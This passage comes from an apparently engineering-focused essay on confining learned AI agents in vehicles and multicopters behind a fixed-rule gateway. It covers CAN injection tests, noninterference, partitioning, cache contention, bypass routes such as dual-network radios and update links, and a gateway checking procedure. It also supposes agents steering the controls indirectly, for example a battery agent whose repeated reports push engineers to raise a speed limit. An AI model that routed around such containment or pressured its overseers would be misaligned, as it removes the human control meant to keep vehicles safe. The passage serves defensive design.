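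In the test, the car had to reach and hold 50, 100 and then 199 kilometres per hour, with stops in between. Every 5 milliseconds, the attack injected one message for full braking and another for no acceleration. With no defence, the car was undrivable. The researchers ran each defence about 15 times and calculated resilience as

*R* = ∫ *v*ₐ d*t* / ∫ *v*₀ d*t*,

where *v*ₐ is the car's speed under attack and *v*₀ its speed in a normal run. Speed added up over time is distance, so *R* is in effect the share of the normal distance that the car still covered.

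| Defence | How it decides | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Naive timing rule | Allows any message that arrives when one is due | 41% |
| Learned agent | Uses the image of recent messages | 90% |
| Bespoke timing rule | Checks timing and limits repeats of the same value | 98% |

The hand-written rule outperformed the agent, as the researchers expected, because they had designed it for this attack. They argue that the rule would do badly against a different attack, such as one with random values, and that training should make the agent less sensitive to such changes. That is plausible, but the 90 per cent figure comes from one kind of attack. An agent they trained in a simulation of the testbed performed poorly on the real hardware, probably because of small differences in timing and message order.

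Resilience defined this way also barely reflects braking. If the filter blocked a genuine brake message, the car would travel further, which would not lower *R*.

When there was no attack, the agent judged 99.7 per cent of messages correctly. For a message that the car sends 50 times a second, an error rate of 0.3 per cent means one wrongly blocked message about every 7 seconds, if the errors are spread evenly. Losing one pedal reading hardly matters because the next arrives 20 milliseconds later, but losing a command that the car sends only once, to switch something on or off, could matter a great deal. Another learned detector in the same comparison, a recurrent neural network, blocked the genuine messages that shift the transmission, which the attack had not touched, and the car never got into drive.

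#### Why this reverses the isolation idea

In the isolation argument, a component with fixed rules sits between the learned agents and the control side. The PASTA agent is a learned component, but it sits between parts of the control side and decides which messages they can exchange. A gateway can't restore the isolation, for the same reason it can't stop Co-Decyber's agents from cutting a module's power. Premise 4 would have to cover every possible pattern of missing messages between the vehicle's own computers.

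Engineers could limit the filter with a fixed rule, but the limit also weakens the defence. Suppose genuine brake messages arrive every 20 milliseconds, and the rule lets the agent block at most two brake messages in a row. Without an attack, the longest gap the agent can cause is 60 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 1.8 metres. Now suppose an attacker adds a false brake message every 5 milliseconds, so that four arrive for each genuine one. Even if the agent recognises all four, it can block the first two but must let the third through, so one false message reaches the brakes for every genuine one.

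The researchers propose moving the defence off the message path, so that the agent would observe the network and interfere with suspicious messages during transmission. If the agent crashed, it could do less harm, because messages would no longer have to pass through it. But this change would not reduce the agent's authority, because the agent could still block a brake message.

A learned filter is much safer when it acts only on what the agents send. A message then reaches the control side only if both the gateway's fixed rules and the filter permit it, so the filter cannot let through anything the rules forbid. At worst it blocks every message, and premise 4 already covers the case where no messages from the agents arrive. The filter is therefore acceptable on the agents' side of the gateway, but it would be dangerous on the control side.

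### Direct actuator commands

When agents command the actuators themselves, the gateway can still refuse values outside an actuator's range. It can do little about values that are normal for a moment and harmful if they last. Suppose a difference in thrust between the multicopter's left and right motors makes the aircraft roll with an angular acceleration of 20 radians per second squared. Starting from level flight, after *t* seconds it has rolled by

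θ = ½ × 20 × *t*² radians.

After 0.05 seconds the roll is about 1.4 degrees, which is normal in flight. If the same difference lasts for 0.3 seconds, the roll is about 52 degrees. The motor values are identical in both cases, so a gateway that checks values one at a time has to permit both. To tell them apart, it would have to track how long the difference lasts or measure the aircraft's orientation, which would make it more like a runtime-assurance monitor.

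Losing an agent's commands is also more dangerous when the agent drives the motors than when it sends setpoints. If an agent driving the motors stops sending commands, nothing balances the aircraft until a backup controller takes over.

A neural network had something close to this authority in a 2026 test in orbit, described in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (2026). The network controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a type of small satellite. The laboratory trained it by reinforcement learning and tested it extensively in simulation and on the ground before sending it to orbit. Within one orbit and without human intervention, the network turned the satellite towards its objective and avoided hazardous conditions. The laboratory did not specify whether the network drove the actuators itself or gave targets to a lower-level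 controller.

The flight also carried two safeguards. A "watchdog" is meant to detect when the network approaches situations that engineers have not verified, and to switch to a backup system. "Guardrails" monitor the satellite's state and the network's outputs, and are meant to step in near a safety limit. Both ran in "shadow mode", computing their responses without acting on them, so they did nothing to contain the network during the flight.

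Shadow mode is still a sensible first step because it can reveal false alarms, and a guardrail that keeps interrupting would make the network useless. But it can't show that an intervention would succeed, because a real one would change the satellite's motion and therefore the network's later inputs. The result is also only weak evidence for a multicopter, which can tip over in a fraction of a second, while a satellite that loses control of its orientation usually has more time to recover.

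### Two research designs for cars

Two projects at the Technical University of Munich connect language models to cars, though neither gives one direct control of the brakes or steering. Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, surround language-model agents with fixed rules. The agents look for security weaknesses and propose responses, which range from notifying someone, a form of advice, to containing a threat, which can resemble filtering. Before any step runs, a guard checks four properties:

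- Task alignment requires the objective to be on an approved list.
- Action alignment requires the type of action to suit that objective.
- Source authorisation requires every input behind the action to come from an authenticated source.
- Data isolation requires the action to write only to trusted destinations.

A separate language model also judges whether the action serves its objective. The action runs only if the fixed rules allow it and the model approves it, so an attacker who fools the model still can't make the guard accept anything the fixed rules reject.

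A different rule in CyberLLM pushes towards stronger action. The decision agent chooses no response or a soft, moderate or hard one. Records of similar incidents can raise that level but never lower it, and if the guard refuses a plan, the next attempt starts at least one level higher. This policy makes sense for an office server, but on a moving car the strongest response may be the most dangerous, for instance if it disconnects a computer involved in steering. None of the four properties limits the car's motion, so a plan to disconnect that computer while the car is in a bend could satisfy all of them unless the designers also make the guard account for speed and position.

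The project's benchmark measured how well CyberLLM finds weaknesses in source code. In nine vehicle software modules with 47 planted vulnerabilities, the fixed rules found 16, or 34 per cent. Adding the language model raised this to 33, or about 70 per cent, with no false alarms on two clean control files. The results are useful for code review, but they provide no evidence that the guard would contain the agents in a moving car.

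The other project used a modified ID.Buzz, an electric van. In *LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems*, Petrovic, Kroth and colleagues (2025) had a language model write code before the vehicle ran, so engineers could inspect it. In their case study, the van stood on a test bench and its hazard lights had to come on within 90 milliseconds after a sensor detected a pedestrian. The learned component running during the test was the image detector, whose message triggered the generated code.

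The van has two gateways instead of one. The "Vehicle Motion Gateway" lets a self-driving system accelerate, brake and steer, and the "Vehicle Network Gateway" gives access to other equipment, such as the hazard lights. Other software translates between a standard catalogue of vehicle signals and the van's CAN messages. Having two gateways could let engineers give agents free use of the lights while keeping strict rules on motion.

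The separation helps only if something also limits which programs can reach the motion gateway. The worked example in the coding template that Petrovic and colleagues gave the language model is a command that adds 0.2 to the vehicle's forward acceleration. The code the model generated for the hazard lights follows the same pattern. Without such a limit, a program written for the lights could presumably also send a motion command.

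Two gateways also complicate premise 4, which must then cover combinations of messages across both. Switching off the headlights is harmless in a parked van, and driving at 80 kilometres per hour may be safe at night with the headlights on. If one gateway permits the first and the other permits the second, the van can be driving at that speed at night without headlights. To prevent this, the gateways would have to share what they have permitted, or a single component would have to check both streams of messages.

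## Keeping the gateway the only route

Premise 1 has to exclude interference through shared hardware as well as a second cable. Agents that share a computer with the flight controller could overwrite its memory, delay its calculations or lower its supply voltage without sending a message.

### A definition of "only route"

Computer security offers an exact definition. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, treats a system as a set of domains that perform actions and observe outputs. Domain *u* is noninterfering with domain *v* if nothing *u* does can influence the outputs *v* observes later. To check this, engineers compare a run of the system with a second run that leaves out all of *u*'s actions. The outputs that *v* observes must be the same in both:

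output(run(*s*₀, α), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(α)), *a*).

Here α is any sequence of actions from the starting state *s*₀, "run" gives the state the system reaches, and *a* is an action *v* uses to observe the result. "Purge" deletes from α the actions of every domain that is not allowed to influence *v*.

This is too strict for a vehicle, because the agents are meant to influence the control side through the gateway. If "purge" deletes all the agents' actions, the two runs differ as soon as a legitimate setpoint gets through, but if it keeps them all, the equation places no restriction on the agents. Rushby uses the term "channel control" for policies that let information pass between two domains only through named components. He adopts Haigh and Young's solution, which is to keep an agent's action only if the gateway acts after it.

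Suppose the route agent writes a setpoint to the gateway's inbox and the gateway forwards it. The agent then writes a second setpoint, and the flight controller reads its input before the gateway acts again. The comparison deletes only the second write, which the gateway has not forwarded, so the flight controller must read the same value in both cases. If the values differ, the agents have a route around the gateway.

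The definition has a gap when there are two gateways. Suppose one agent can write only to the first gateway and another agent only to the second. Once both gateways have acted, the comparison keeps both writes in their original order. The definition therefore allows the control side to respond to which agent wrote first, even though neither gateway had that information. This is another reason to prefer a single gateway.

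Nobody can test every sequence, so Rushby proves a theorem that replaces the condition on sequences with conditions on single steps. One condition that is especially useful to a designer is that no single step by an agent may change any system state that the control side can observe. For instance, an agent may fill the gateway's inbox, but not a buffer that the flight controller reads. Rushby reports a subtle flaw in an older method, which deleted the permitted channel from the model and then proved that the remaining parts were isolated.

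The definition also leaves out time. Its model counts steps instead of seconds, so a system can satisfy the equation and still deliver the right value 20 milliseconds late. For a vehicle, the control side's observations have to include when each value arrives.

### Memory, time, input/output and power

Partitions are protected shares of a computer in which separate programs run. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) requires that software in one partition not affect the behaviour or performance, including timing, of software in another. The benchmark is an ideal system in which each partition has its own processor, devices and dedicated lines to the others. Partitions that share a computer should contain faults as well as that system would.

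ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has a related requirement called freedom from interference, which means that no failure in one element may cascade into another and violate a safety requirement. The standard groups the possible causes of interference under memory, timing and execution, and the exchange of information. Freedom from interference is weaker than noninterference because it allows any influence that doesn't violate a safety requirement.

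Memory is the easiest resource to divide. A memory management unit, a circuit in the processor, checks every address a program uses against a table that only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can change. According to Rushby, the Phobos I spacecraft failed after a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. Engineers can also add the address checks to the program itself, which in one implementation slowed execution by only 4 per cent. But they have to analyse every program, including each new version of the agents' software.

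Some devices write to memory without going through the memory management unit. If the multicopter's camera delivers images this way and the obstacle agent gives it a wrong address, an image could overwrite the flight controller's variables. Rushby suggests either restricting the addresses a device can produce, for example by hard-wiring some of its address lines, or giving the device a private connection to memory. Both remedies make the hardware harder to reuse in another design.

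Devices that accept commands need a trusted program to check those commands before they arrive. On the Clementine spacecraft, a software fault sent garbage over a bus (a shared data line) that had no such check, and an attached device interpreted the garbage as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

Partitions on one processor share its power supply, and even separate computers may share one. Suppose a regulator that can deliver 4 amperes feeds both computers on the multicopter. The flight controller needs 0.5 amperes, and the agents' computer usually needs 2. If all five agents run their neural networks at once and their computer draws 4 amperes, the voltage drops and the flight controller may restart in the air. Separate regulators, with a current limit on the agents' side, prevent this but add some weight. The agents can still drain a shared battery, so the flight controller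 also needs a reserve that they can't draw on.

### Separate computers or one chip

| Layout | What the agents and the controls share | Protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate computers | A cable, and perhaps a power supply | Gateway on the cable, separate regulators | Weight, space, cooling and maintenance |
| Partitions on one core | Processor, memory, devices and power | Memory management unit, fixed time slots | Waiting for the next slot |
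| Partitions on several cores | The same, plus caches and memory traffic at the same instant | The same, plus limits on traffic or idle cores | Lost computing capacity, more testing |

Separate computers come closest to Rushby's benchmark, and aircraft traditionally used them. He counted as many as 50 processors across the major functions of a large transport aircraft. He also argued that the separation made flying harder. Thrust and pitch affect each other, but separate computers controlled them, so the two systems kept disturbing each other in turbulence. Designers who separate learned agents from controllers should check for similar effects, since each side will react to the other with little information about its planned actions.

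*The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) describes a shift in cars from over 100 separate control units to a few zonal or central computers, which need less wiring and are easier to update. A manufacturer that adds agents to such a car may well put them on the same chip as some of the controls.

ARINC 653, an aircraft software standard for sharing a processor, defines how programs in partitions use the operating system, which gives each partition fixed time windows in a repeating schedule. Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, quotes a warning that compliance does not assure robust partitioning, since the standard doesn't cover all of the hardware and software. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* (DiVito, 1998) addresses part of that problem by stating the partitioning requirements mathematically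 and applying them to three simplified designs.

#### Contention between cores

Fixed windows work best when only one program runs at a time. On a chip with four cores, the flight controller may run on the first while the agents run on the others. All four cores usually share the path to main memory and a cache, which is a small, fast memory for recently used data. When the agents load data into the cache, they can push out data that the flight controller is about to use. The controller then has to fetch that data from the slower main memory, where its request may also have to queue.

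In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (2019), Bechtel and Yun ran a task on its own core of a popular embedded chip. The task took more than 300 times as long when programs designed to cause contention ran on the other cores. Dividing the cache between the cores didn't prevent this slowdown, because the programs were competing for a buffer inside the cache. Limiting each core's memory traffic did help, but the same limit would slow the agents.

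Ordinary agents would presumably cause much less contention than programs written to create it. But large neural networks often don't fit in a cache, so they normally generate heavy memory traffic. Rushby noted that even on the single-core processors of the 1990s, the worst-case running time was often twice the average.

Aviation authorities address these problems in their guidance on multicore processors, AMC 20-193 from Europe's EASA (2022) and AC 20-193 from the US FAA (2024). Applicants have to identify interference channels, the features of a chip through which one program can disturb another, and verify their measures against them. Applicants who demonstrate robust partitioning may verify their programs separately, but the rest have to test with all the software running together. If the agents changed every few weeks, applicants without robust partitioning would have to repeat the timing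 tests just as often.

Shared caches can also leak information. *FIVADMI* (Mahbub, Nehme and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks in which one program infers another's secret key from patterns in the cache. This matters for premise 1 if the control side recognises the gateway's messages by a key, because anyone who learned the key from the agents' side could forge those messages. A gateway on its own chip avoids this particular leak.

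### How a delay weakens stability

Contention can endanger a vehicle by delaying messages, even if every message is correct. A control loop's correction always arrives a little late. If it arrives half a cycle late, it pushes the vehicle in the direction it is already swinging, and the swing can grow.

A loop's crossover frequency *f* is the frequency at which a disturbance travels once round the loop and returns the same size. Its phase margin is the extra lag at that frequency, in degrees of a cycle, that would bring the loop to the edge of instability. A constant delay of τ seconds reduces the phase margin by 360 × *f* × τ degrees.

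For a loop with a crossover of 2 hertz, one cycle lasts half a second. A delay of 20 milliseconds is 4 per cent of that cycle, so the cost is

360 × 2 × 0.02 = 14.4 degrees.

In a loop with a crossover of 2 hertz, a delay of 20 milliseconds reduces a 45-degree phase margin to 30.6 degrees. The vehicle still flies, but it overshoots more and takes longer to settle after a gust. A delay of 62.5 milliseconds removes the whole margin. In a faster loop, with a crossover of 10 hertz, which is plausible for the innermost loop of a small multicopter, 20 milliseconds adds 72 degrees of phase lag and makes a loop with a 45-degree margin unstable.

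Contention could easily produce such a delay. If the controller's calculation normally takes 1 millisecond and the agents make it take 21 times as long, the extra delay is 20 milliseconds. The agents have sent no wrong message, and each motor command is correct for the measurement it is based on, but it arrives late. The delay also depends on how busy the agents are, so a test flight over open fields might not reveal a problem that appears above a cluttered substation.

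### Fixed time slots

Engineers can prevent this by giving the controller fixed time slots that no other program can use. In one of Rushby's examples, a partition gets 20 milliseconds in every 100. If the agents get stuck in a loop, a timer returns the processor to the kernel at the end of their slot, and the controller starts on time.

Fixed slots make the delay predictable but don't remove it. A measurement that arrives just after the controller's slot ends waits 80 milliseconds, which adds 57.6 degrees of phase lag in the 2-hertz loop. With a slot of 0.1 milliseconds in every millisecond, the wait is at most 0.9 milliseconds and adds about 0.65 degrees. Switching partitions a thousand times a second took too much of the capacity of ordinary processors in 1999. Rushby expected specialised ones to do it with 5 to 10 per cent of theirs.

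The slots protect the controller only if nothing else uses its resources during its slot. A camera transferring an image at that time slows the controller's access to memory, and a signal from another device interrupts its calculation. Rushby therefore wants both the transfer and the signal delayed until the right partition runs. The controller should also never wait for an answer from the agents, and can instead read the latest setpoint from a buffer.

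On a chip with several cores, the simplest way to protect a time slot is to leave the other cores idle during it. If the controller needs one of four cores for 20 per cent of the time, leaving the other three idle during that time wastes 15 per cent of the chip's capacity. Accepting that loss may be easier than proving that three busy cores can't slow the controller too much.

#### Slots on a network

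A network needs the same protection, because one faulty computer can send constantly and keep all the others from sending, which engineers call a "babbling idiot" failure. On a time-triggered network, where each computer has scheduled times to send, a separate component called a bus guardian can block messages at other times. The guardian needs its own copy of the schedule and a clock that doesn't depend on the computer it guards. In one design Rushby examined, the guardian took its timing from that computer, so a computer that lost track of the time could still send at the wrong times for short periods.

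On the CAN networks common in cars, computers send messages in response to events. A guardian can't check whether an event was real, so it can only limit how often each computer sends. When two computers try to send at once, the message with the lower ID number goes first, so an agent computer using low numbers could keep delaying messages to the brakes. Giving the control side the lower numbers helps, but even its messages must wait for any message already being sent to finish.

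#### Self-organisation inside a schedule

Qosja, Meckel and Obermaisser combine self-organising agents with a fixed schedule, although such a schedule seems to remove the flexibility these agents need. *Time-Triggered Organic Computing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Vehicles Using List Scheduling* describes their design, which comes from the University of Siegen. The car's computers divide tasks among themselves by exchanging short messages called hormones, which raise or lower a computer's suitability for a task. The most suitable computer takes the task. A scheduler then calculates when each task runs and when each message is sent. The hormone exchange has reserved slots that no other task may use.

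Qosja and colleagues tested the protection by making a randomly chosen computer send at the wrong times. The system blocked the messages that the computer sent outside its own time slots. They ran the test in a simulator with dummy tasks, so it supports the logic of the design but can't show how well real hardware would keep time.

The design would need two changes to support the isolation argument. First, the designers would have to fix the control side's slots in advance, as Qosja and colleagues do for the hormones, and let the agents negotiate only over the rest. The schedule depends on which computer won each task, so the agents' negotiations could otherwise alter the times that a guardian enforces. Second, the designers would have to confine control tasks to control-side computers, which would leave fewer spares. The current design lets tasks move to any computer. In the paper's example,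 antilock braking moves to another active computer if its own and the backup fail, and that computer might also be running learned agents.

### Routes around the gateway

Partitions and time slots protect the resources that designers know the two sides share, but many bypass routes come from connections added for another purpose.

#### Components on two networks

In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher and colleagues studied a car with a fast network for critical functions, such as the engine and brakes, and a slower one for less critical equipment. Two of the car's computers were on both networks, including the telematics unit, which connects the car to outside services. Nobody had designed this unit as a gateway, but it gave devices on the slow network a way to affect the fast one.

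Five years later, Miller and Valasek reported in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* that they could affect the steering and brakes of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. The car's radio was on both internal networks. A separate chip stood between the radio's main processor and those networks, but it accepted new software from the radio's side. Premise 2 of the isolation argument therefore failed as well as premise 1. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

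Large aircraft separate their systems into a control domain, an airline information domain and passenger domains. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) points out that some components the control domain uses to communicate with the ground also serve the passenger domains, so the separation is "not absolute". This observation identifies a place to look for a bypass route, but it comes from a review of aircraft designs and is weaker evidence than the experiments on cars.

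The remedy is to disconnect the component from one of the networks and send whatever it still needs through the gateway. If it only needs readings, such as the vehicle's speed, a one-way link is enough. However, the gateway then has to handle more kinds of messages, and a one-way link can't confirm that a reading arrived. Some cars need a larger change. In the simplest layout that Mahbub and colleagues describe, all the control units share one bus, so engineers have to split the wiring before they can add a gateway.

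#### Maintenance and update links

Checkoway and colleagues examined a car's connections to the outside world in their 2011 paper *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. They could control the car's systems through any of four routes: workshop diagnostic equipment, the CD player, Bluetooth and the mobile phone link. The workshop equipment is especially relevant here because it is designed to reach the control units and change them.

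Remote updates create a similar route without a workshop visit. If an update for the flight controller passes through the agents' computer, the agents may be able to change or trigger it. The control side should accept only software with a valid digital signature from the manufacturer, and only when the vehicle is parked. A physical switch that disconnects the update line while the vehicle is operating gives stronger protection, because no message can reconnect the line. But someone then has to visit the vehicle to update it, which removes one of the advantages of remote updates that Liotou and colleagues list. A vehicle with a known security flaw may have to wait for that visit.

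#### Shared sensors and databases

Rushby considers it safe for two partitions to read the same sensor value, but problems arise when one of them can also change the sensor's settings. If the obstacle agent switches a range finder to its long-range mode, the landing controller may lose the short-range readings it relies on. The control side can keep sole authority over the settings and send the agents copies of the readings, but then the agents can't adjust the sensor to their task. A second sensor would let them do so, but it would add weight.

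The agents can also influence the flight controller through a shared map. Suppose they add obstacles to a map that the controller uses to avoid collisions. An agent that deletes a power line from this map changes how the aircraft will fly without sending it a command. The designers can send every map change through the gateway as a message to the control side, or they can keep two maps. With two maps, the aircraft will sometimes stop because the route agent has planned a path blocked by a wire that is only on the flight controller's map.

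#### Links to other vehicles

An agent's influence can leave the vehicle by radio and come back through a receiver on the control side. For example, if the inspection aircraft's radio agent reports a false position to a second aircraft, and that aircraft turns to avoid it, the first aircraft's collision-avoidance system then reacts to the turn. This can happen even when every gateway works perfectly. In the Co-Decyber convoy, the follower copies the leader's path, so an agent on the leader could influence the follower's steering just by changing where the leader drives.

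Designers can send all incoming radio messages through the gateway and compare them with the vehicle's own sensor readings before the control side uses them. The comparison takes time, and it can't confirm the messages that would be most useful, such as a warning about a stopped car around a bend, where the sensors can't detect it. The control side might still slow the vehicle gently in response to an unconfirmed warning, but not swerve.

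#### People who act on the agents' advice

Even if the gateway's rules apply to an operator's commands, the agents can still affect the controls by influencing the people who can change those rules. If the battery agent reports after every flight that the speed limit is wasting energy, an engineer may eventually raise the limit. The new limit could be unsafe even if the report is true. To close this route, someone who doesn't rely on the agents' reports has to analyse each change to the gateway or the control side. This analysis takes time from skilled staff, who will probably feel more pressure to skip it if the agents' advice is usually good.

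### Checking the topology automatically

A program can search for bypass routes in a diagram of the vehicle. Engineers list every component and draw an arrow from each one to the others it can affect. The program removes the gateway from the diagram and follows the arrows from the agents. If it reaches anything on the control side, it has found a bypass route. On the inspection multicopter, the search would find the path from the agents through the companion computer's forwarding software and along the operator's cable to the flight controller. The search takes a tiny fraction of a second even for a car with 100 control units, so engineers can repeat it after every design change.

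The search doesn't prove noninterference, because a component may misuse a connection that the diagram allows. It also can't find a route that is missing from the diagram, so the diagram has to include power lines, shared caches, update tools and radio links as well as data cables. Keeping it accurate over the vehicle's life takes most of the effort, since a workshop that fits a new radio may not update the diagram.

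*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate a related check. A language model turns an engineer's description into a formal model of the vehicle's network, and turns written security guidelines into formal rules. Conventional software then checks the formal model against the rules. One example rule requires all messages from the car's main computer to a zone controller to travel by Ethernet in a particular format. A similar rule could require every message from the agents to the control side to pass through the gateway.

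They illustrate the topology check with an example, but the success rates they report, between 70 and 100 per cent, are for other tasks, such as identifying signals in source code. The conventional rule checker is the more trustworthy half of the method, but if the language model leaves a cable out of the network model, the checker will approve a network that doesn't match the vehicle. Engineers would need to compare the network model with the actual wiring, perhaps by recording which computers exchange messages on a test vehicle, although a recording won't show a link that was idle at the time.

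One route around the gateway can't be removed, because the agents and the control side are on the same vehicle and anything the agents move also moves the vehicle. If an agent swings the inspection camera, the aircraft tilts slightly and the flight controller has to correct it. Strict noninterference is therefore impossible for any agent that controls a moving part. The designers can limit how fast the camera moves and count its effect among the disturbances that the flight controller must withstand, as they already do for wind, but this leaves less margin for wind.

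## What the gateway does with each message

Once the agents have no other route to the control side, the isolation depends on how the gateway treats each message. On the inspection multicopter, suppose the route agent sends a position setpoint every 120 milliseconds, and the latest one moves the target 40 centimetres along the power line. The gateway puts it through this procedure:

```
when message m arrives on link s at time t:
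    if s is not a registered agent link:              reject
    if t - taken[s] < min_gap[s]:                     reject
    taken[s] = t
    if m has the wrong length or checksum:            reject
    if m.type is not allowed for s:                   reject
    if m.type is not allowed in the present mode:     reject
    if t - time_sent(m.telemetry_number) > max_age:   reject
    if not (low <= m.target <= high):                 reject
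    if not (distance(m.target, last) <= max_step):    reject
    last = m.target
    build a new message from m.type and m.target
    send the new message to the flight controller
in every case, record s, t, m and the result
```

A rejected message goes no further, and the flight controller keeps its previous target.

| Check | Rule for this setpoint | Unplanned behaviour it stops |
|---|---|---|
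| Sender | Only the route agent's link may carry setpoints | The battery agent starts steering the aircraft home itself |
| Frequency | At least 100 ms between messages | Message floods, for instance when two agents answer each other ever faster |
| Format | Exact length, correct checksum | Malformed messages that could crash the software behind the gateway |
| Type | Position setpoints only | New message types, such as motor commands after an agent's retraining |
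| Mode | Only during an inspection | Setpoints that interfere with a landing or with the operator |
| Age | Based on measurements at most 150 ms old | Stale commands from an overloaded or stuck agent |
| Range | Inside the approved area | Targets that lead the aircraft away from the site |
| Rate of change | At most 0.5 m from the last forwarded target | Violent swings when agents pull the plan in opposite directions |

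### How the checks work

The gateway should identify a sender by the connection its message arrives on, because an agent can copy a name or password written inside a message. NASA's Security Agent only checked a code word. ECSS's *Time Triggered Ethernet* (2020), a draft European standard for spacecraft networks, assigns each outgoing channel to exactly one computer, which may send only on its own channels. The multicopter's five agents share a computer, so each would need its own partition and channel.

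The gateway checks how often an agent is sending messages before it reads their contents, since a flood of messages could otherwise keep it busy reading ones it will reject. Each agent has its own message allowance because a malfunctioning radio agent could use up a shared one and leave none for the route agent.

Car makers already record much of the information needed for the format, type and frequency checks. According to *Advanced IDPS Architecture for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kalli Valappil, Vogel and colleagues), the files that define a car's internal network include each message's length and frequency. Engineers can derive a list of permitted messages from these files.

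The mode has to come from a source the agents can't alter. In openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, a device called the panda sits between the software and the car's CAN network. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that control messages pass only while a variable called "controls_allowed" is set. Turning on cruise control sets it, and pressing the brake must always clear it immediately. Comma.ai also uses only messages the car maker designed for driver assistance, because the car's own protections apply to them.

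To measure age, the gateway numbers every packet of measurements it sends to the agents. Each setpoint must include the number of the packet it was based on, and the gateway looks up when it sent that packet. Kopetz (2002), in *Time-Triggered Real-Time Computing*, calls the time a measurement stays usable its accuracy interval, which depends on how fast the measured quantity changes. If the aircraft flies at up to 5 metres per second and can tolerate a position error of 0.75 metres, the interval is 0.75 / 5 = 0.15 seconds. An agent that responds too slowly fails this check, and a stuck agent that repeats an old message soon fails it too. An agent that attaches the newest number to an old plan would pass.

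The procedure above accepts a target only if it can confirm that the target is in range. An easy mistake is to reject only targets above the maximum or below the minimum. In standard computer arithmetic, "greater than" and "less than" are both false when either value is "not a number", so that check would accept "not a number", which disarms a motor in PX4's motor messages.

The frequency and rate-of-change checks together limit speed. The target can move at most 0.5 metres per message, and messages are at least 0.1 seconds apart, so it can't move faster than 5 metres per second. But the rate-of-change check can lock out a healthy agent. If interference destroys three setpoints in a row, the next is 1.6 metres ahead of the last forwarded target. The gateway rejects it and every later one until the agent finds out which target the gateway last forwarded and resumes from there.

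Rejecting a message with an excessive target is more predictable than moving the target back to the limit, which would make the aircraft follow a command that no agent computed. For example, if the agent asks for a point 2 metres east and 0.5 metres north, and the gateway limits each coordinate to 0.5 metres, the aircraft heads north-east instead of almost due east, perhaps towards the wire.

When a setpoint passes all the checks, the gateway copies its type and coordinates into a new message, sends that message to the flight controller, and discards the original. Spare bytes and unused fields therefore never reach the control side. The flight controller receives only messages in the gateway's own format, so the gateway and the flight controller can't interpret an oddly formed message differently.

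The gateway's last step is to record the message. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateway security principles* call for a gateway to provide visibility of the data that pass through it. The gateway should also record rejected messages and the rule each one broke, because a rise in rejections may be an early sign that the agents' behaviour has changed. In Kalli Valappil and colleagues' design, only the server that enforces the security policy can write to the log files, so an intruder in another program can't edit them. A flood of rejected messages could still fill the storage. At 1,000 messages a second and 100 bytes each, the record would grow by 360 megabytes an hour, so the gateway should count repeats instead of storing each one.

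### The bandwidth limit

Aircraft networks have a standard way to limit each sender's traffic. Avionics Full Duplex Switched Ethernet (AFDX), which Airbus uses on the A380, divides a physical cable into one-way "virtual links". Each has a maximum frame size *L*, where a frame is one packet on the cable, and a minimum gap between frames. Gutiérrez, Palencia and González Harbour, in *Response time analysis in AFDX networks*, give the permitted gaps as powers of two from 1 to 128 milliseconds. With *L* in bytes and the gap *G* in seconds, the limit in bits per second is

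*R* = 8*L* / *G*.

A link that allows 200 bytes every 8 milliseconds therefore carries at most 8 × 200 / 0.008 = 200,000 bits per second.

Ethernet also adds 20 bytes of markers and spacing to every frame, which raises the load on the cable in the example to 220,000 bits per second. If the 200 bytes are the agent's data alone, the total overhead is 67 bytes and the load is 267,000 bits per second. *Optimal Configuration of Virtual Links for Avionics Network Systems* (An, Kim and Kim, 2015) requires the sum of these loads over all virtual links to stay within the network's capacity. Five agents, each with one link at the higher load, would use about 1.3 per cent of a 100-megabit cable.

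Like a bus guardian, this limit must not depend on the computer it restrains. In the ECSS draft, the switches also check the traffic, using a token bucket. Each link has an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a cap. Each frame uses some of the allowance, and the switch drops any frame for which too little is left.

A limit at the sender also turns a burst of messages into a queue. Gutiérrez and colleagues bound the delay of the *p*-th packet in a burst at *p* times the gap plus less than a millisecond. If an agent issues ten setpoints at once on a link with a 128-millisecond gap, the last may leave 1.28 seconds later. By then, an aircraft flying at 5 metres per second has travelled 6.4 metres.

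When several senders compete for one receiver, a network can delay some senders or store the surplus messages. Kopetz (2013) considers both approaches unsuitable for real-time data. A gateway can avoid a queue on its own side with what avionics engineers call a sampling port, where each new message overwrites the previous one. In AFDX, however, messages still queue at the sender regardless of port type, so the gateway also needs the age check.

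### The temporal firewall and the DECOS gateways

The timing of a message can also disturb the control side, for instance when its arrival interrupts a calculation. Kopetz's temporal firewall prevents this. The sender writes its data into memory. A communication system copies the data into memory on the receiver's side at times fixed in advance, and the receiver reads it on its own schedule. Only data crosses the interface, so the sender can't make the receiver start a task or wait.

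The temporal firewall carries state information, such as "valve A is at 75 degrees", not event information, such as "valve A has moved by 5 degrees". The difference matters because gateways drop messages. If the multicopter's gateway drops the setpoint "go to 41.0 metres", the next setpoint corrects the error. If it drops "go 0.4 metres further east", every later target is wrong by 0.4 metres, and accidentally sending that message twice causes a similar error. The gateway should therefore permit only absolute targets.

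All of this depends on a shared clock. The ECSS draft requires at least four computers to help set the time if the network must tolerate one clock that fails in an arbitrary way, and at least seven if it must tolerate two. Other computers can follow the time without helping to set it. The agents' computer should be one of these, because otherwise the agents could influence when the control side's messages arrive.

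The temporal firewall protects timing only. A dangerous setpoint crosses it exactly on schedule, so the gateway still has to check values.

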